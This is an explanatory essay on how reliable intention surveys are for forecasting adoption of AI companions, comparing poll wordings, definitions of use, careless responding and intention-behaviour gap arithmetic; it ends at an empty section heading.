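# How reliable are intention surveys for forecasting uptake of AI companions?

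## AI companions and the questions surveys ask about them

An AI companion is an AI system that people use for friendship, emotional support, romance or company. Some are apps that companies design and market for that purpose, while others are general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that people treat as a friend or confidant. Since at least 2024, pollsters have asked people whether they would befriend, confide in or date such a system, and forecasters are tempted to read the answers as future demand.

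An intention survey, strictly speaking, asks people what they plan to do. Forecasters use the answers to estimate uptake, the share of a population that uses a product. An uptake figure is hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it counts everyone who has ever tried the product or only regular or daily users. Survey results on AI companions also depend heavily on what respondents took the term to mean and on the exact question they were asked, and headlines about AI romance often leave out both.

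### Apps for company, and chatbots that people use for it

Replika and Character.AI are the usual examples of dedicated companion apps. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) describes such apps as generative AI chatbots that hold personal two-way conversations, appear as customisable partner-like avatars, and are marketed with promises of friendship, emotional support or romance. It reports that Character.AI and a similar app, Chai, have each had 10 million downloads from Google's app store. The companion apps examined in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) give characters a gender, an age and a background story, and add generated images, synthetic voices and video calls.

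ChatGPT is a different sort of product from companion apps such as Replika, though perhaps less different than it looks. *Digital Companionship* (2025) places both on a spectrum from help with tasks to companionship, with ChatGPT nearer the first end and Replika nearer the second. A spectrum seems right because people can move along it without changing products. The Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) describes how AI entered everyday life as a tool for drafting emails and summarising reports, and how people over time began turning to general-purpose chatbots for emotional support and personal guidance.

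Researchers define AI companions differently. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) defines them by the social role they offer, which may be friend, mentor, relative or romantic partner. *Playing Games with My Heart* acknowledges that some use of ChatGPT counts as companionship but studies only apps presented as made for it. The widest definition comes from the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University, which counts as "AI companion users" people who have used large language models for social, emotional and personal purposes. Shimabukuro (2026) reports that 83% of that group had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI.

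The broad definition is more useful for forecasting because it is based on what people do, not on how app stores label the product. But survey respondents may have a narrower definition in mind. Someone who takes "AI companion" to mean an animated girlfriend on a phone may sincerely say they won't use one, then spend months talking to ChatGPT about a divorce. The broad definition would count that person as a user despite their answer.

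### Openness, intention, expectation, probability

Pollsters can ask about a person's future with an AI companion in at least four ways, and the answers are not interchangeable.

Openness involves the least commitment. Respondents say they could imagine using an AI companion, or would consider it, but don't commit to a plan or date. One question about openness is "Would you ever consider talking to an AI companion?"

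A stated intention is an answer saying that one plans, or is likely, to do something, such as a "yes" to "Do you plan to start using an AI companion in the next six months?" Many people are open to things they have no plan to do, such as learning Italian.

A behavioural expectation is a person's own estimate of what they will do, whatever they now intend. A survey might ask, "Leaving aside what you plan today, do you think you will be using an AI companion six months from now?" Someone may have no intention of using one but still expect to end up doing so, because they already use a chatbot at work and know what their evenings are like. Someone else may intend to use one but expect that they won't. Whether intentions or expectations predict behaviour better is an empirical question.

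A survey can ask people to state their expectation as a numerical probability, with a question such as "What is the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that you will use an AI companion in the next six months?" This avoids the ambiguity of words like "probably," which can mean 55 percent to one person and 90 percent to another. It also records small chances that a yes-or-no question misses. Suppose a hundred people each put their chance at 10 percent. None of them intends to use a companion, so all would answer no to an intention question, but if their estimates are right, about ten of them will use one.

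*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 18% of Americans said AI already heavily influences their daily routine, another 45% expected it to within five years, and 16% expected that AI would never significantly affect them. Unlike most questions about companions, this one has a time limit. But it covers the influence of AI in general, and a person can expect that without expecting to confide in a chatbot.

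### What pollsters have asked about companions

On October 16, 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 5,484 US adults three questions, each ending "with an AI chatbot companion": *Do you think you could ever form a deep emotional bond* (2025), *Do you think you could ever have a romantic relationship* (2025) and *Do you think you could ever have an erotic or sexualized relationship* (2025). If the answers are in the same order as in YouGov's later tables for these questions, 1% answered "I already have" to the question about an emotional bond, 3% "definitely", 8% "probably", 18% "probably not", 61% "definitely not" and 9% "not sure". A larger share, 81%, answered "definitely not" to each of the other two questions.

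A week later, between October 23 and 27, YouGov (2025) asked the same three questions of 1,770 US adults in a survey for Yahoo. This time, 6% said they already had an emotional bond with a chatbot or definitely or probably could form one, compared with 12% the week before. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the Yahoo survey's margin of error is 3.1 points, and it is narrower for percentages this small. The order of the questions may explain it. In the Yahoo survey, YouGov first asked respondents who had used chatbots whether they felt addicted to them, whether chatbots made them smarter or dumber, and whether chatbots made them more or less social. Those questions may have put people off the idea of a bond, but nobody ran an experiment to test this. A forecaster who relied on the first poll would have started with an estimate of demand twice as high as one who relied on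 the second.

By April 2026 the share of people who had bonded with a chatbot or thought they could was back at 11%, in YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 US adult citizens. The survey also asked whether people had ever used AI for each of a list of tasks. One was conversation "for companionship", which 14% said they had done, 14% had not done but would consider, and 69% would not consider. Answers seem to depend on the kind of relationship named in the question: 28% had talked to an AI for companionship or would consider it, compared with 11% for a bond and 6% for romance. According to YouGov's own account of the results, *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems*, 16% of adults under 45 thought they definitely or probably could form a bond with a chatbot, against 5% of older adults.

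*Artificial Intelligence and Relationships* (Wang and Toscano, 2024) reports a survey of 2,000 adults aged 18 to 39, which YouGov conducted for the Institute for Family Studies, a US research group, between May 20 and June 7, 2024. YouGov asked them how they felt about "having an AI friend", a robot or virtual entity that would simulate human interaction and provide emotional support. The favourable answer was "I see potential benefits and I am open to it". Respondents could also say that they had mixed feelings, were uncomfortable and preferred human relationships, objected on ethical or social grounds, were not sure, or already had an AI friend. Only those who were neither married nor cohabiting got a parallel question about a virtual companion or robot as a romantic partner.

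In a survey of 1,000 US adults on May 11, 2026, Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026), the question began "If given the opportunity" and went on: "how likely are you to consider AI as a potential romantic partner?" About 88% chose "not likely at all", and the three "likely" answers together drew 8%. (In the same survey, Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports, 35% said they had used an AI companion app at least once.)

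In Britain, YouGov asked how comfortable people would feel forming a long-term connection with an AI companion. YouGov did not give a fieldwork date or sample size in its article on the results. Only 14% of respondents called themselves very or somewhat familiar with AI companions, so many were judging something they hardly knew. Of those familiar with them, 35% said they would be comfortable, compared with 14% of all respondents. People who would consider an AI companion for some purpose mostly wanted help with tasks (52%) or learning (50%), while 9% chose emotional support or companionship. Many of these respondents seem to have understood "AI companion" to mean something close to an assistant.

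| Survey and fieldwork | Who answered | Subject of the question | Favourable, or already doing it | Unfavourable | Mixed or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Toscano, May 20–June 7, 2024 | US adults aged 18–39 | AI friend | 11% | 57% | 32% |
| Same survey | Those not married or cohabiting | AI romantic partner | 7% | 71% | 22% |
| YouGov, October 16, 2025 | US adults | Deep emotional bond | 12% | 79% | 9% |
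| YouGov, same poll | US adults | Romantic relationship | 6% | 89% | 5% |
| YouGov, same poll | US adults | Erotic or sexualized relationship | 6% | 88% | 5% |
| YouGov for Yahoo, October 23–27, 2025 | US adults | Deep emotional bond | 6% | 88% | 6% |
| Same survey | US adults | Romantic relationship | 3% | 93% | 4% |
| YouGov, April 1–5, 2026 | US adult citizens | Deep emotional bond | 11% | 77% | 12% |
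| Same survey | US adult citizens | Romantic relationship | 6% | 86% | 7% |
| Same survey | US adult citizens | Conversation for companionship | 28% | 69% | 3% |
| Verasight, May 11, 2026 | US adults | Considering AI as a romantic partner | 8% | 92% | not offered |
| YouGov, Britain, undated | British adults | Comfort with a long-term connection | 14% | 75% | not given |

Gen Digital's *Made For You* (2026), a press release from the company behind Norton security software, reported that 77% of current online daters would consider dating an AI and suggested that the idea "is now mainstream". The figure comes from Gen Digital's *Norton Insights Report* (2026), which polled 14,003 adults in 14 countries in July and August 2025. People already looking for a partner through an app are an unusual group, which probably explains much of the gap between 77% and Verasight's 8%. The 77% figure therefore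 shouldn't be generalized to a whole population.

Nearly all of these questions measure openness. None of those in the table gives a date, mentions a price or names a product. YouGov's "could ever" covers the rest of a person's life, and "could" refers to capacity, so someone may say they could fall for a chatbot and avoid chatbots for that reason. The British question is about a feeling. Verasight's wording looks most like an intention question because it has a scale of likelihood, but it measures how likely people are to "consider" something, and they may then decide against it. YouGov came closest to describing a product in the Yahoo survey, when it asked whether people would ever consider wearing a chatbot "companion" device, such as a necklace, that answers questions by text message. On that question 16% were favourable, compared with 6% for an emotional bond, but it had no price or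 date either.

Other surveys have even less to do with intention. The *UK National Survey on Attitudes to AI Companions* (2025) put 22 questions to 2,073 adults in December 2024, beginning with familiarity and use. According to the data archive's description, the rest covered acceptable design, benefits and concerns, children, older adults, mental health and governance. The description mentions no question about what respondents themselves planned to do. Some polls ask about society at large. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) reports on a YouGov poll of 9,912 people in six economies. Among those aged 18 to 24, 48% thought "AI intimacy companions" would improve human happiness through emotional support in the next decade. Only 17% of all respondents would consider using an "AI intimacy doll" themselves.

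### From the answers to a forecast

Wang and Toscano cautiously infer future demand from attitudes. They write that the 32% of young adults who have mixed views about an AI friend, or are unsure, represent "the possibility of a significant increase in users in future years". A bolder forecaster would present the 11% who are open to an AI friend, or already have one, as the future market.

Any such forecast sorts people into intenders, who stated an intention to use the product, and non-intenders, who did not. To get from their answers to a figure for uptake, it needs six premises:

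1. The answer expresses an intention, so that a person who says they could or would consider using an AI companion plans to use one.
2. The thing the pollster asked about is the thing the forecaster later counts as use.
3. The forecaster knows the follow-through rate, which is the share of intenders who later use the product.
4. The non-intender adoption rate, which is the share of non-intenders who later use the product anyway, is small, or the forecaster knows it.
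5. Rates that researchers learned from other products hold for AI companions.
6. People can foresee their own use of an AI companion.

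## What counts as using an AI companion

A forecast of AI companion use has to be checked against a measured figure, and the measured figures differ widely. In four surveys of US adults between July 2025 and May 2026, the share who used or had used AI for company ranged from 4% to 35%. A forecast of 15% would have looked much too high, about right or much too low, depending on which survey it was compared with. Expert panels have the same problem when their forecasts of AI companionship depend on a poll result.

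AP-NORC (2025), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked people how often they used AI for companionship, and 16% reported at least some use. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Rainie and Husser (2026) of Elon University classed 27% of adult internet users as companion users in *The Rise of AI Companions*. Verasight reported the highest figure, finding that 35% had tried a companion app.

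| Survey and fieldwork | Wording | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, July 10–14, 2025 | "About how often do you use artificial intelligence (AI) for": companionship | 1,437 adults, probability panel | 16% at all, 6% daily |
| Pew Research Center, February 17–23, 2026 | "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" | 5,119 adults, probability panel; only chatbot users got this question | 4% of all adults for companionship, 10% for emotional support or advice |
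| Rainie and Husser, May 18–22, 2026 | "Which ways have you used AI in the past 6 months?" | 4,031 internet-using adults, opt-in panel matched to census data | 27% for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement |
| Verasight, May 11, 2026 | "Have you ever used AI companion apps?" | 1,000 adults, panel with mixed recruitment | 35% at least once, 8% "frequent" users |

### Ever, regular and daily use

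Ever use means having used an AI companion at least once, however long ago. Regular use means using one at some minimum rate, and daily use means about once a day or more. Researchers have no agreed minimum for regular use, so a forecaster has to choose one. Several times a week is convenient because it was one of AP-NORC's answer options. In that survey, 16% of respondents used AI for companionship at all, 9% did so at least several times a week, and 6% at least daily. A lower threshold would count more people as regular users. In Robb and Mann's survey of US teenagers, cited in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), roughly three-quarters had used an AI companion and more than half did so at least a few times a month.

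Figures for "ever used" include people who have stopped using the product. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later, by which time 108 had stopped using it. All 439 would count as having ever used Character.AI, but only 331 would count as current users. The real rate of quitting may be higher, since people who have lost interest in an app have less reason to answer a survey about it. Heavier users were more likely to continue. People who had named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots were about as likely to quit as everyone else.

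Verasight's 35% includes everyone who had ever used a companion app, made up of 10% who had used one exactly once, 17% who had used one several times, and 8% who called themselves frequent users, though Verasight didn't define "frequent". Rainie and Husser asked about use in the past six months. Pew asked, in the present tense, "do you ever use", which leaves out people who have quit.

AP-NORC's figure is harder to classify because AP-NORC asked people how often they use AI now, but *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) describes the 16% as people who report "ever using" it for companionship. Someone who tried a companion in 2023 and soon stopped using it could reasonably answer either "less often" or "never".

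These differences also affect trends. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) explains that before 2026, Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot. The rise from 33% of adults in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026 probably understates the growth, because the earlier figure includes people who had tried a chatbot but no longer used one, while the later figure counts only current users.

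### Which purposes count

Rainie and Husser counted people as users if they had used AI for at least one of seven purposes in the past six months. The last column of this table shows each share multiplied by 27%, which gives a rough share of all adult internet users.

| Purpose | Share of Elon's companion users | Share of adult internet users |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
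| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| Company when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Role-playing scenarios | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

Entertainment is by far the most common purpose. Under this definition, someone who asked ChatGPT for a limerick and never used it for anything personal would count as a companion user. If entertainment didn't count, the total would be between 10% and 27%. It would be at least 10% because people who asked for personal advice would still qualify, and it would reach 27% if everyone who ticked entertainment also ticked another qualifying purpose.

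The two headline figures, 27% and 4%, differ by a factor of nearly seven, but the surveys' results are close for similar purposes. About 5% of the adult internet users in Elon's survey had turned to AI for company when lonely, compared with Pew's 4% for companionship. About 10% in Elon's survey had asked AI for advice on personal matters, the same as Pew's share for emotional support or advice.

The gap between AP-NORC's 16% and Pew's 4% is more puzzling, since both surveys asked about companionship and Pew's came seven months later, when one would expect more use. One possible explanation is that Pew also asked about emotional support. A person who talks to ChatGPT after a bad day could report that to Pew as emotional support and keep "companionship" for something closer to friendship. AP-NORC's list of eight uses had no similar alternative, so the same person might have chosen companionship.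 Between 10% and 14% of Pew's respondents used chatbots for at least one of the two purposes, depending on how far the groups overlap, and the top of that range is within AP-NORC's margin of error of 3.6 points. AP-NORC also asked about "AI" in general, which might include a smart speaker, while Pew asked about chatbots. Only an experiment that gave each version to a random half of one sample could show how much each difference matters.

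Verasight's 35% probably has more to do with what people understood by "AI companion apps". Pew found that only 3% of adults use Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps. Use of other companion apps, and the many people who try an app and drop it, are unlikely to explain the gap between 3% and 35%. More likely, many respondents counted ChatGPT or another assistant, as many of YouGov's British respondents seem to have done when asked about AI companions.

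For a forecast about US adults, I would therefore use 4% to 5% as the best current estimate for companionship in the narrow sense, and 10% to 16% for a broader category that includes emotional support.

### Who answers, and how carefully

AP-NORC and Pew use probability panels, which invite randomly chosen households to join, so nearly everyone has a known chance of selection. People sign themselves up for opt-in panels such as YouGov's. These volunteers may spend more time online than other people and so use more AI, although pollsters weight the results to match the population on age, education and other traits. Verasight recruits through random addresses, random text messages and online targeting. The type of panel can't explain most of the spread in the figures, because AP-NORC and Pew both used probability panels and got 16% and 4%. Elon used an opt-in panel, and its result on loneliness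 was close to Pew's.

Opt-in panels tend to have more people who don't pay attention. *More than just noise* describes careless responding as a failure to read or properly process a question, which is different from adjusting an answer to look good. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19*, a guide to protecting survey data, cites estimates that problem respondents make up from 4–7% to 30% of opt-in panels. These respondents also tend to answer "yes", which is a serious problem when hardly anyone does what the question asks about.

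Suppose that 2% of people really use an AI companion, that 4% of respondents answer at random, and that half of those say yes. The reported share is:

reported share = (1 − c) × p + c × y

Here p is true use, c is the share of careless respondents, and y is the share of careless respondents who say yes. The reported share is 0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 50% = 3.9%, almost twice the true figure, and about half of the apparent users are careless respondents. If 30% of respondents were careless, the reported share would be 16.4%. The error is much less important for common behaviour. If true use were 40% and 4% of respondents were careless, the reported share would be 40.4%.

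The answer options affect the size of the error too. AP-NORC offered six frequencies, from "almost constantly" to "never", and five of them count as use, so someone answering at random would be counted as a user five times out of six. To be counted as a companionship user in Pew's survey, a random respondent would have to say yes twice, first to using chatbots and then to using them for companionship, which would happen one time in four. If 4% of respondents answered at random, they would add about 3.3 points to AP-NORC's figure and 1 point to Pew's. The difference would explain only about 2 of the 12 points between the two figures.

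AP-NORC removed 89 interviews in which people had skipped at least half the questions, rushed, or given the same answer to every item in every grid. Some unreliable answers may remain, since 2% of respondents said they used AI "almost constantly" for shopping, which is hard to believe. The same share said so for companionship, so AP-NORC's 6% for daily companionship use may be somewhat too high.

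Pew's results by age suggest that its figure isn't mostly noise. In *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026), use for companionship falls from 7% of adults under 30 to 1% of those 65 and over, and use for emotional support falls from 20% to 2%. Careless answers alone would produce this pattern only if young people answered far more carelessly than old people.

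Carelessness can't explain Verasight's result by itself either. Three of Verasight's four answer options counted as use, so about 44% of respondents would have had to answer at random to turn a true 4% into 35%. Still, some answers in that survey look unstable. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), 40% of 496 respondents said they had never interacted with a chatbot. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026), only 26% of 504 respondents said so. The two groups add up to the full sample of 1,000, so Verasight presumably split it in half, and a 14-point gap between the halves is too large to attribute to chance. Perhaps some chatbot users chose "never" because it was the closest option to "not applicable".

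### Embarrassment

People may also admit to using ChatGPT but hide that they confide in it. Verasight's *A third of Americans view AI-as-therapist users negatively* (2026) found that 35% of respondents had a negative view of people who use AI as a therapist or mentor, and 10% had a positive view. Using a chatbot at all seems much less embarrassing. In a Pew survey, only 14% of people who don't use chatbots gave fear of other people's judgment as even a minor reason.

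It is unclear how many people do this. All four surveys took place mainly or entirely online, which should reduce the problem because respondents don't have to admit anything to an interviewer. But 39% of companion users in Elon's survey said they had told AI things they would not tell other people, and some of them may not want to tell a pollster either.

Researchers can estimate under-reporting with a list experiment. They give half the respondents a list of, say, four harmless activities and ask how many they have done, but not which ones, so nobody has to admit to any one activity. The other half get the same list plus "talked to an AI for companionship". The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who have done the extra activity. If the first group averages 2.00 and the second 2.10, about 10% have talked to an AI for companionship. A forecaster could then compare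 that figure with the share who admit it when asked directly.

The method is imprecise. If each harmless activity applies to half of respondents, independently of the others, a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 12 points, which is too large to be useful for a behaviour that may involve 4% of adults. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take nearly 40,000 respondents.

### Companionship by another name

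Some people have what a researcher would call an AI companion but wouldn't use the word themselves. The best evidence comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study that shares its title with the Elon survey. The researchers surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. When asked their main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbot they used most. Of the 237 participants who donated their chat histories (4,664 sessions in all), 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' AI classifier counted as companionship.

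The share of companionship users on a single app was 12%, 51% or 93%, depending on the measure. The lowest figure is low partly because the question allowed only one main reason for using the app. Someone who used Character.AI mostly for fun and sometimes for comfort had to choose fun. In their follow-up, Zhang and colleagues instead asked about the extent of each use separately, because people's uses overlapped.

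The highest figure counts anyone with at least one companionship conversation, which is a low bar for people who donated about twenty sessions each on average. People willing to share their chats may also differ from other users, and the classifier could count a romantic scene as companionship when the user thought of it as writing fiction. All the participants had chosen an app built around characters, so none of the three percentages applies to chatbot users in general. But the study shows that asking people for their main purpose can miss a lot of companionship.

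*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), Elon University's report on its survey, gives examples from general chatbots. It quotes one respondent who used AI to vent suicidal feelings but said, "I don't feel a relationship with it." Even among people whom Rainie and Husser classed as companion users, 45% described AI as just a tool, like a search engine or calculator. Only 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante, but 31% of the same group said yes when asked directly whether they considered AI a friend. Similarly, 20% ticked loneliness as something they had used AI for in the past six months, while 38% agreed that they sometimes chatted with AI just to feel less alone.

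The definition of use affects how forecasts are checked as well as how they are made. Someone who rules out using an AI companion and then confides in ChatGPT may still answer no when a pollster asks about companionship a year later, which would make the forecast look accurate. A forecaster interested in the behaviour should ask about specific activities, such as discussing feelings or chatting to feel less alone, and use the same wording in both surveys.

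### Records of conversations

Companies that run chatbots can see what people do without asking them, which avoids both embarrassment and careless answers. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) uses 2025 studies by Anthropic and OpenAI to estimate that between 3.4% and 39.8% of general chatbot use resembles companionship. The low figure is the sum of Anthropic's categories for companionship, role-play and emotional conversation. The high figure comes from OpenAI's categories for emotional support, role-play, and casual conversation and small talk. Much of the gap may therefore depend on whether small talk counts as companionship, a problem of definition that pollsters also face.

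Even with a perfect definition, the share of conversations that involve companionship can differ widely from the share of users who have them. If 4 of 100 chatbot users each have 50 companionship conversations a month, and the other 96 each have 20 conversations about work, companionship makes up about 9% of conversations but involves 4% of users. If all 100 have 20 conversations a month, and 30 of them have a single conversation about loneliness, companionship makes up 1.5% of conversations but involves 30% of users. A forecaster can't convert one figure into the other without knowing how these conversations are spread across users. Even then, the converted figure would cover only one company's users, and by Pew's measure about half of US adults don't use chatbots at all.

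Web traffic has the same limitation. Qian and colleagues examined 110 platforms using data from January to March 2025, mostly from websites rather than phone apps. Romantic and sexual companion sites had about 29 million unique visitors a month, compared with 13 million for sites that mix romance, support and other functions. But visitors to the mixed sites came back about 16 times a month, compared with about 3 times for the romantic ones, so the mixed sites had more visits overall.

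Qian and colleagues recommend that the UK's AI Security Institute ask chatbot companies what percentage of their use is companion-like. For checking forecasts, it would be more useful to know what percentage of users have such conversations in a given month, and on how many days.

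## How individual intentions relate to total uptake

Even when a survey defines what counts as using an AI companion and asks whether people intend to use one by a given date, some people who say yes won't use one, and some who say no will. Psychologists call this mismatch the intention–behaviour gap. The gap can be wide even when the share of people who say they will use a product is close to the share who do, because the two kinds of error cancel out in the total.

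### Intenders, non-intenders and users

People fall into four groups, depending on whether they intended to do something and whether they later did it. The table shows these groups for an imaginary population of 1,000, using the names from *Implementation intentions*, a chapter on health behaviour by Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues (2015).

| | Later used a companion | Did not use one | Total |
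|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to use one | 40 ("inclined actors") | 60 ("inclined abstainers") | 100 |
| Did not intend to | 72 ("disinclined actors") | 828 ("disinclined abstainers") | 900 |
| Total | 112 | 888 | 1,000 |

Here 10% of people are intenders, the follow-through rate is 40%, and the non-intender adoption rate is 8%. These numbers are invented, and realistic ones for companions need evidence of their own. But the arithmetic is the same for any product:

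uptake = s × c + (1 − s) × n

In this equation, s is the share of intenders, c is the follow-through rate, and n is the non-intender adoption rate. The economist F. Thomas Juster applied the same equation, with different letters, to cars and household appliances in *Predictions Based on Consumer Surveys* (1966). In the example, uptake is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 0.112, or 11.2%.

The survey's 10% would have been close to the actual uptake of 11.2% because two groups nearly cancelled out. Of the 100 intenders, 60 never used a companion, while 72 of the 112 users (64%) had not intended to. Nothing guarantees that these groups will offset each other. With the same 10% survey result, uptake would have been 7.6% if 4% of non-intenders had adopted a companion, and 18.4% if 16% had.

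Uptake is much more sensitive to n than to c in this example because there are nine non-intenders for every intender. Raising n by one percentage point adds 0.9 points to uptake, while raising c by one point adds only 0.1. A forecaster with only a rough estimate of what non-intenders will do can therefore predict uptake only roughly, even if they know exactly how many intenders will follow through.

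### Predicting persons and predicting totals

Psychologists usually judge intentions by their correlation with behaviour. A correlation of 0 means that people's intentions tell us nothing about who will act, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone does what they said. For a two-by-two table, with u standing for uptake, the correlation is:

r = (c − n) × √[s(1 − s) / u(1 − u)]

The example gives 0.32 × √(0.09 / 0.0995), or about 0.30, which is poor for predicting which individuals will use a companion. Assuming that all 1,000 people would do as they said would be wrong for 132 of them, compared with 112 if the forecast were that nobody would use one.

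A survey can also predict individuals well and get the total badly wrong. Suppose 40% of people say they intend to use a companion, half of them do, and no one else does. The correlation between intention and use is 0.61, and every user had said they would be one, but uptake is 20%, half the share who said they intended to use one. Conversely, if 10% of people intend to use a companion, and 10% of both intenders and non-intenders end up using one, the survey gets the total exactly right but is useless for predicting who the users will be.

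A survey of American women shows the difference in real data. According to Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, 40.5% of the women in the 1970 National Fertility Survey intended to have more children, and 34.0% had more in the next five years. Of those who intended to, 66% did, compared with 12% of the others. The correlation works out at about 0.56, nearly twice that in the invented example, but the intention share missed the total by 6.5 points instead of 1.2. (Part of the miss may be a matter of timing, since the main question seems to have had no deadline and some of the women may have had children later.)

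A high correlation between individuals' intentions and their behaviour is no evidence that a survey will get total uptake right. Nor does an accurate total show that people did what they said they would. People who defend a forecast of AI companion use by saying that "intentions predict behaviour" are probably relying on evidence about individuals, not totals.

### How well intentions predict what a person does

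The evidence that individual intentions predict behaviour is fairly strong by the standards of psychology. Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw (*The Theory of Reasoned Action*, 1988) found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour across 87 behaviours. Paschal Sheeran got the same average in 2002 by combining ten earlier meta-analyses, which covered 422 studies. Sheeran and Webb (*The Intention–Behavior Gap*, 2016) add that intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes, social norms or personality do.

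A correlation of 0.53 means that intentions account for 28% (0.53 squared) of the variation in behaviour. Other reviews give lower figures. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) gives a range of 18% to 23%.

Intentions also appear to predict behaviour better when people report what they did than when researchers measure it. Conner and Norman cite a review in which intention, together with people's sense of control over the behaviour, explained 26% of the variation in self-reported physical activity but only 12% when researchers measured activity objectively. For a wider set of behaviours, the figures were 31% and 20%. With AI companions, the intentions people state in January will probably match the use they report in July more closely than the use recorded in their chat histories.

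These are all correlations, so they don't show that changing someone's intention would change their behaviour. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviewed 47 experiments that tested this. In each one, researchers randomly assigned people either to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something or to a control group, then compared the two groups' behaviour. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

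Prestwich and colleagues take this to mean that intentions control behaviour less than the correlations had suggested. Conner and Norman similarly compare effects equivalent to correlations of 0.08 to 0.18 in experiments with correlations of 0.40 to 0.48 in other studies. But these figures aren't directly comparable, because the treatments changed intentions by only 0.66 standard deviations. Dividing the 0.36 change in behaviour by 0.66 gives a change of 0.55 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intention, about what one would expect from a correlation of 0.53. The experiments may still overstate the effect of intentions, since a treatment can also affect behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching people how to do something.

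Total uptake depends on how much uptake rises when more people become intenders. If an advertising campaign doubles the share of intenders in the invented example from 10% to 20%, and c and n stay the same, uptake rises from 11.2% to 14.4%. A 10-point rise in intention therefore produces a 3.2-point rise in use. The increase may be even smaller, because people newly persuaded by an advertisement may be less committed than those who already had a plan.

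### Failed intentions and unplanned use

Sheeran's 2002 review also examined which people cause the gap between intentions and behaviour. Prestwich and colleagues report that in studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, a median of 47% of intenders did not act, while only 7% of non-intenders did. Sheeran and Webb therefore conclude that people who intend to act but don't are "mainly responsible" for the gap. In marketing, *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) cites Sheeran for the view that buying without having intended to is less likely than intending to buy and not doing so.

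A forecaster could easily conclude that non-intenders hardly matter and that the main task is to mark down the intenders' answers. Older data on cars suggest the opposite. In *Empirical Evidence* (1966), Juster describes a US Census Bureau survey that asked households in July 1964 about their plans to buy a car and went back to them the following January. By then, 67 of 395 households had bought one. Only 13 of the buyers (19%) had said in July that they would definitely or probably buy within six months. If "intenders" also includes households that might buy, households that planned to buy within twelve months and households that didn't know, they still made only 35 of the 67 purchases. The other 32 buyers had said they had no plans at all. (A strike made new cars scarce that autumn, which may have held back some intenders.)

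Both findings can be true because one is about rates and the other about numbers of people. Sheeran's medians show that a typical intender is much more likely to fail to act than a typical non-intender is to act. But when intenders are rare, a small percentage of non-intenders can outnumber them. The next table applies Sheeran's two rates, c = 53% and n = 7%, to populations of 1,000 with different shares of intenders.

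| Share of intenders | Intenders who don't act | Non-intenders who act | Total who act | Non-intenders as a share of those who act | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 235 | 35 | 300 | 12% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 94 | 56 | 162 | 35% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 47 | 63 | 116 | 54% | 0.43 |
| 5% | 24 | 67 | 93 | 72% | 0.35 |

At these rates, failed intentions outnumber unplanned actions only if more than about 13% of people intend to act. Shares that high are normal in health psychology, where researchers often study things that many people mean to do, such as exercise. They are much less common for a purchase like a car, which most households aren't planning at any given moment. In Juster's survey, only 26 of the 395 households (7%) definitely or probably planned to buy within six months.

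The low share of intenders explains most of the difference between the two findings. If Sheeran's rates had applied to a sample with 7% intenders, about 65% of car buyers would have been non-intenders, but the actual figure was 81%. The rest of the difference arises mainly because 15% of the non-intenders in Juster's survey bought a car, about twice Sheeran's 7%.

The average correlation of 0.53 may not apply to a new product, because the correlation depends partly on how many people intend to use it. In the last column of the table, the correlation falls from 0.50 when half of people are intenders to 0.35 when 5% are, with c and n unchanged. Intentions to use something unusual can therefore correlate less with behaviour even if people are just as good at keeping to their plans.

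AI companions are probably closer to cars than to exercise in this respect. In the YouGov polls, only 6% to 12% of US adults said they had formed, or could form, a deep emotional bond with a chatbot, and presumably fewer would say they planned to. Most future users may therefore come from people who state no intention. Sheeran's 47% failure rate may not apply either. In one study cited by Prestwich and colleagues, 70% of women who had not examined their breasts as intended said they forgot. In another, 45% of people who had not exercised as planned said they were too busy. Neither forgetting nor being busy is much of an obstacle to opening a chatbot that is already on one's phone.

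### Why the rates depend on the question

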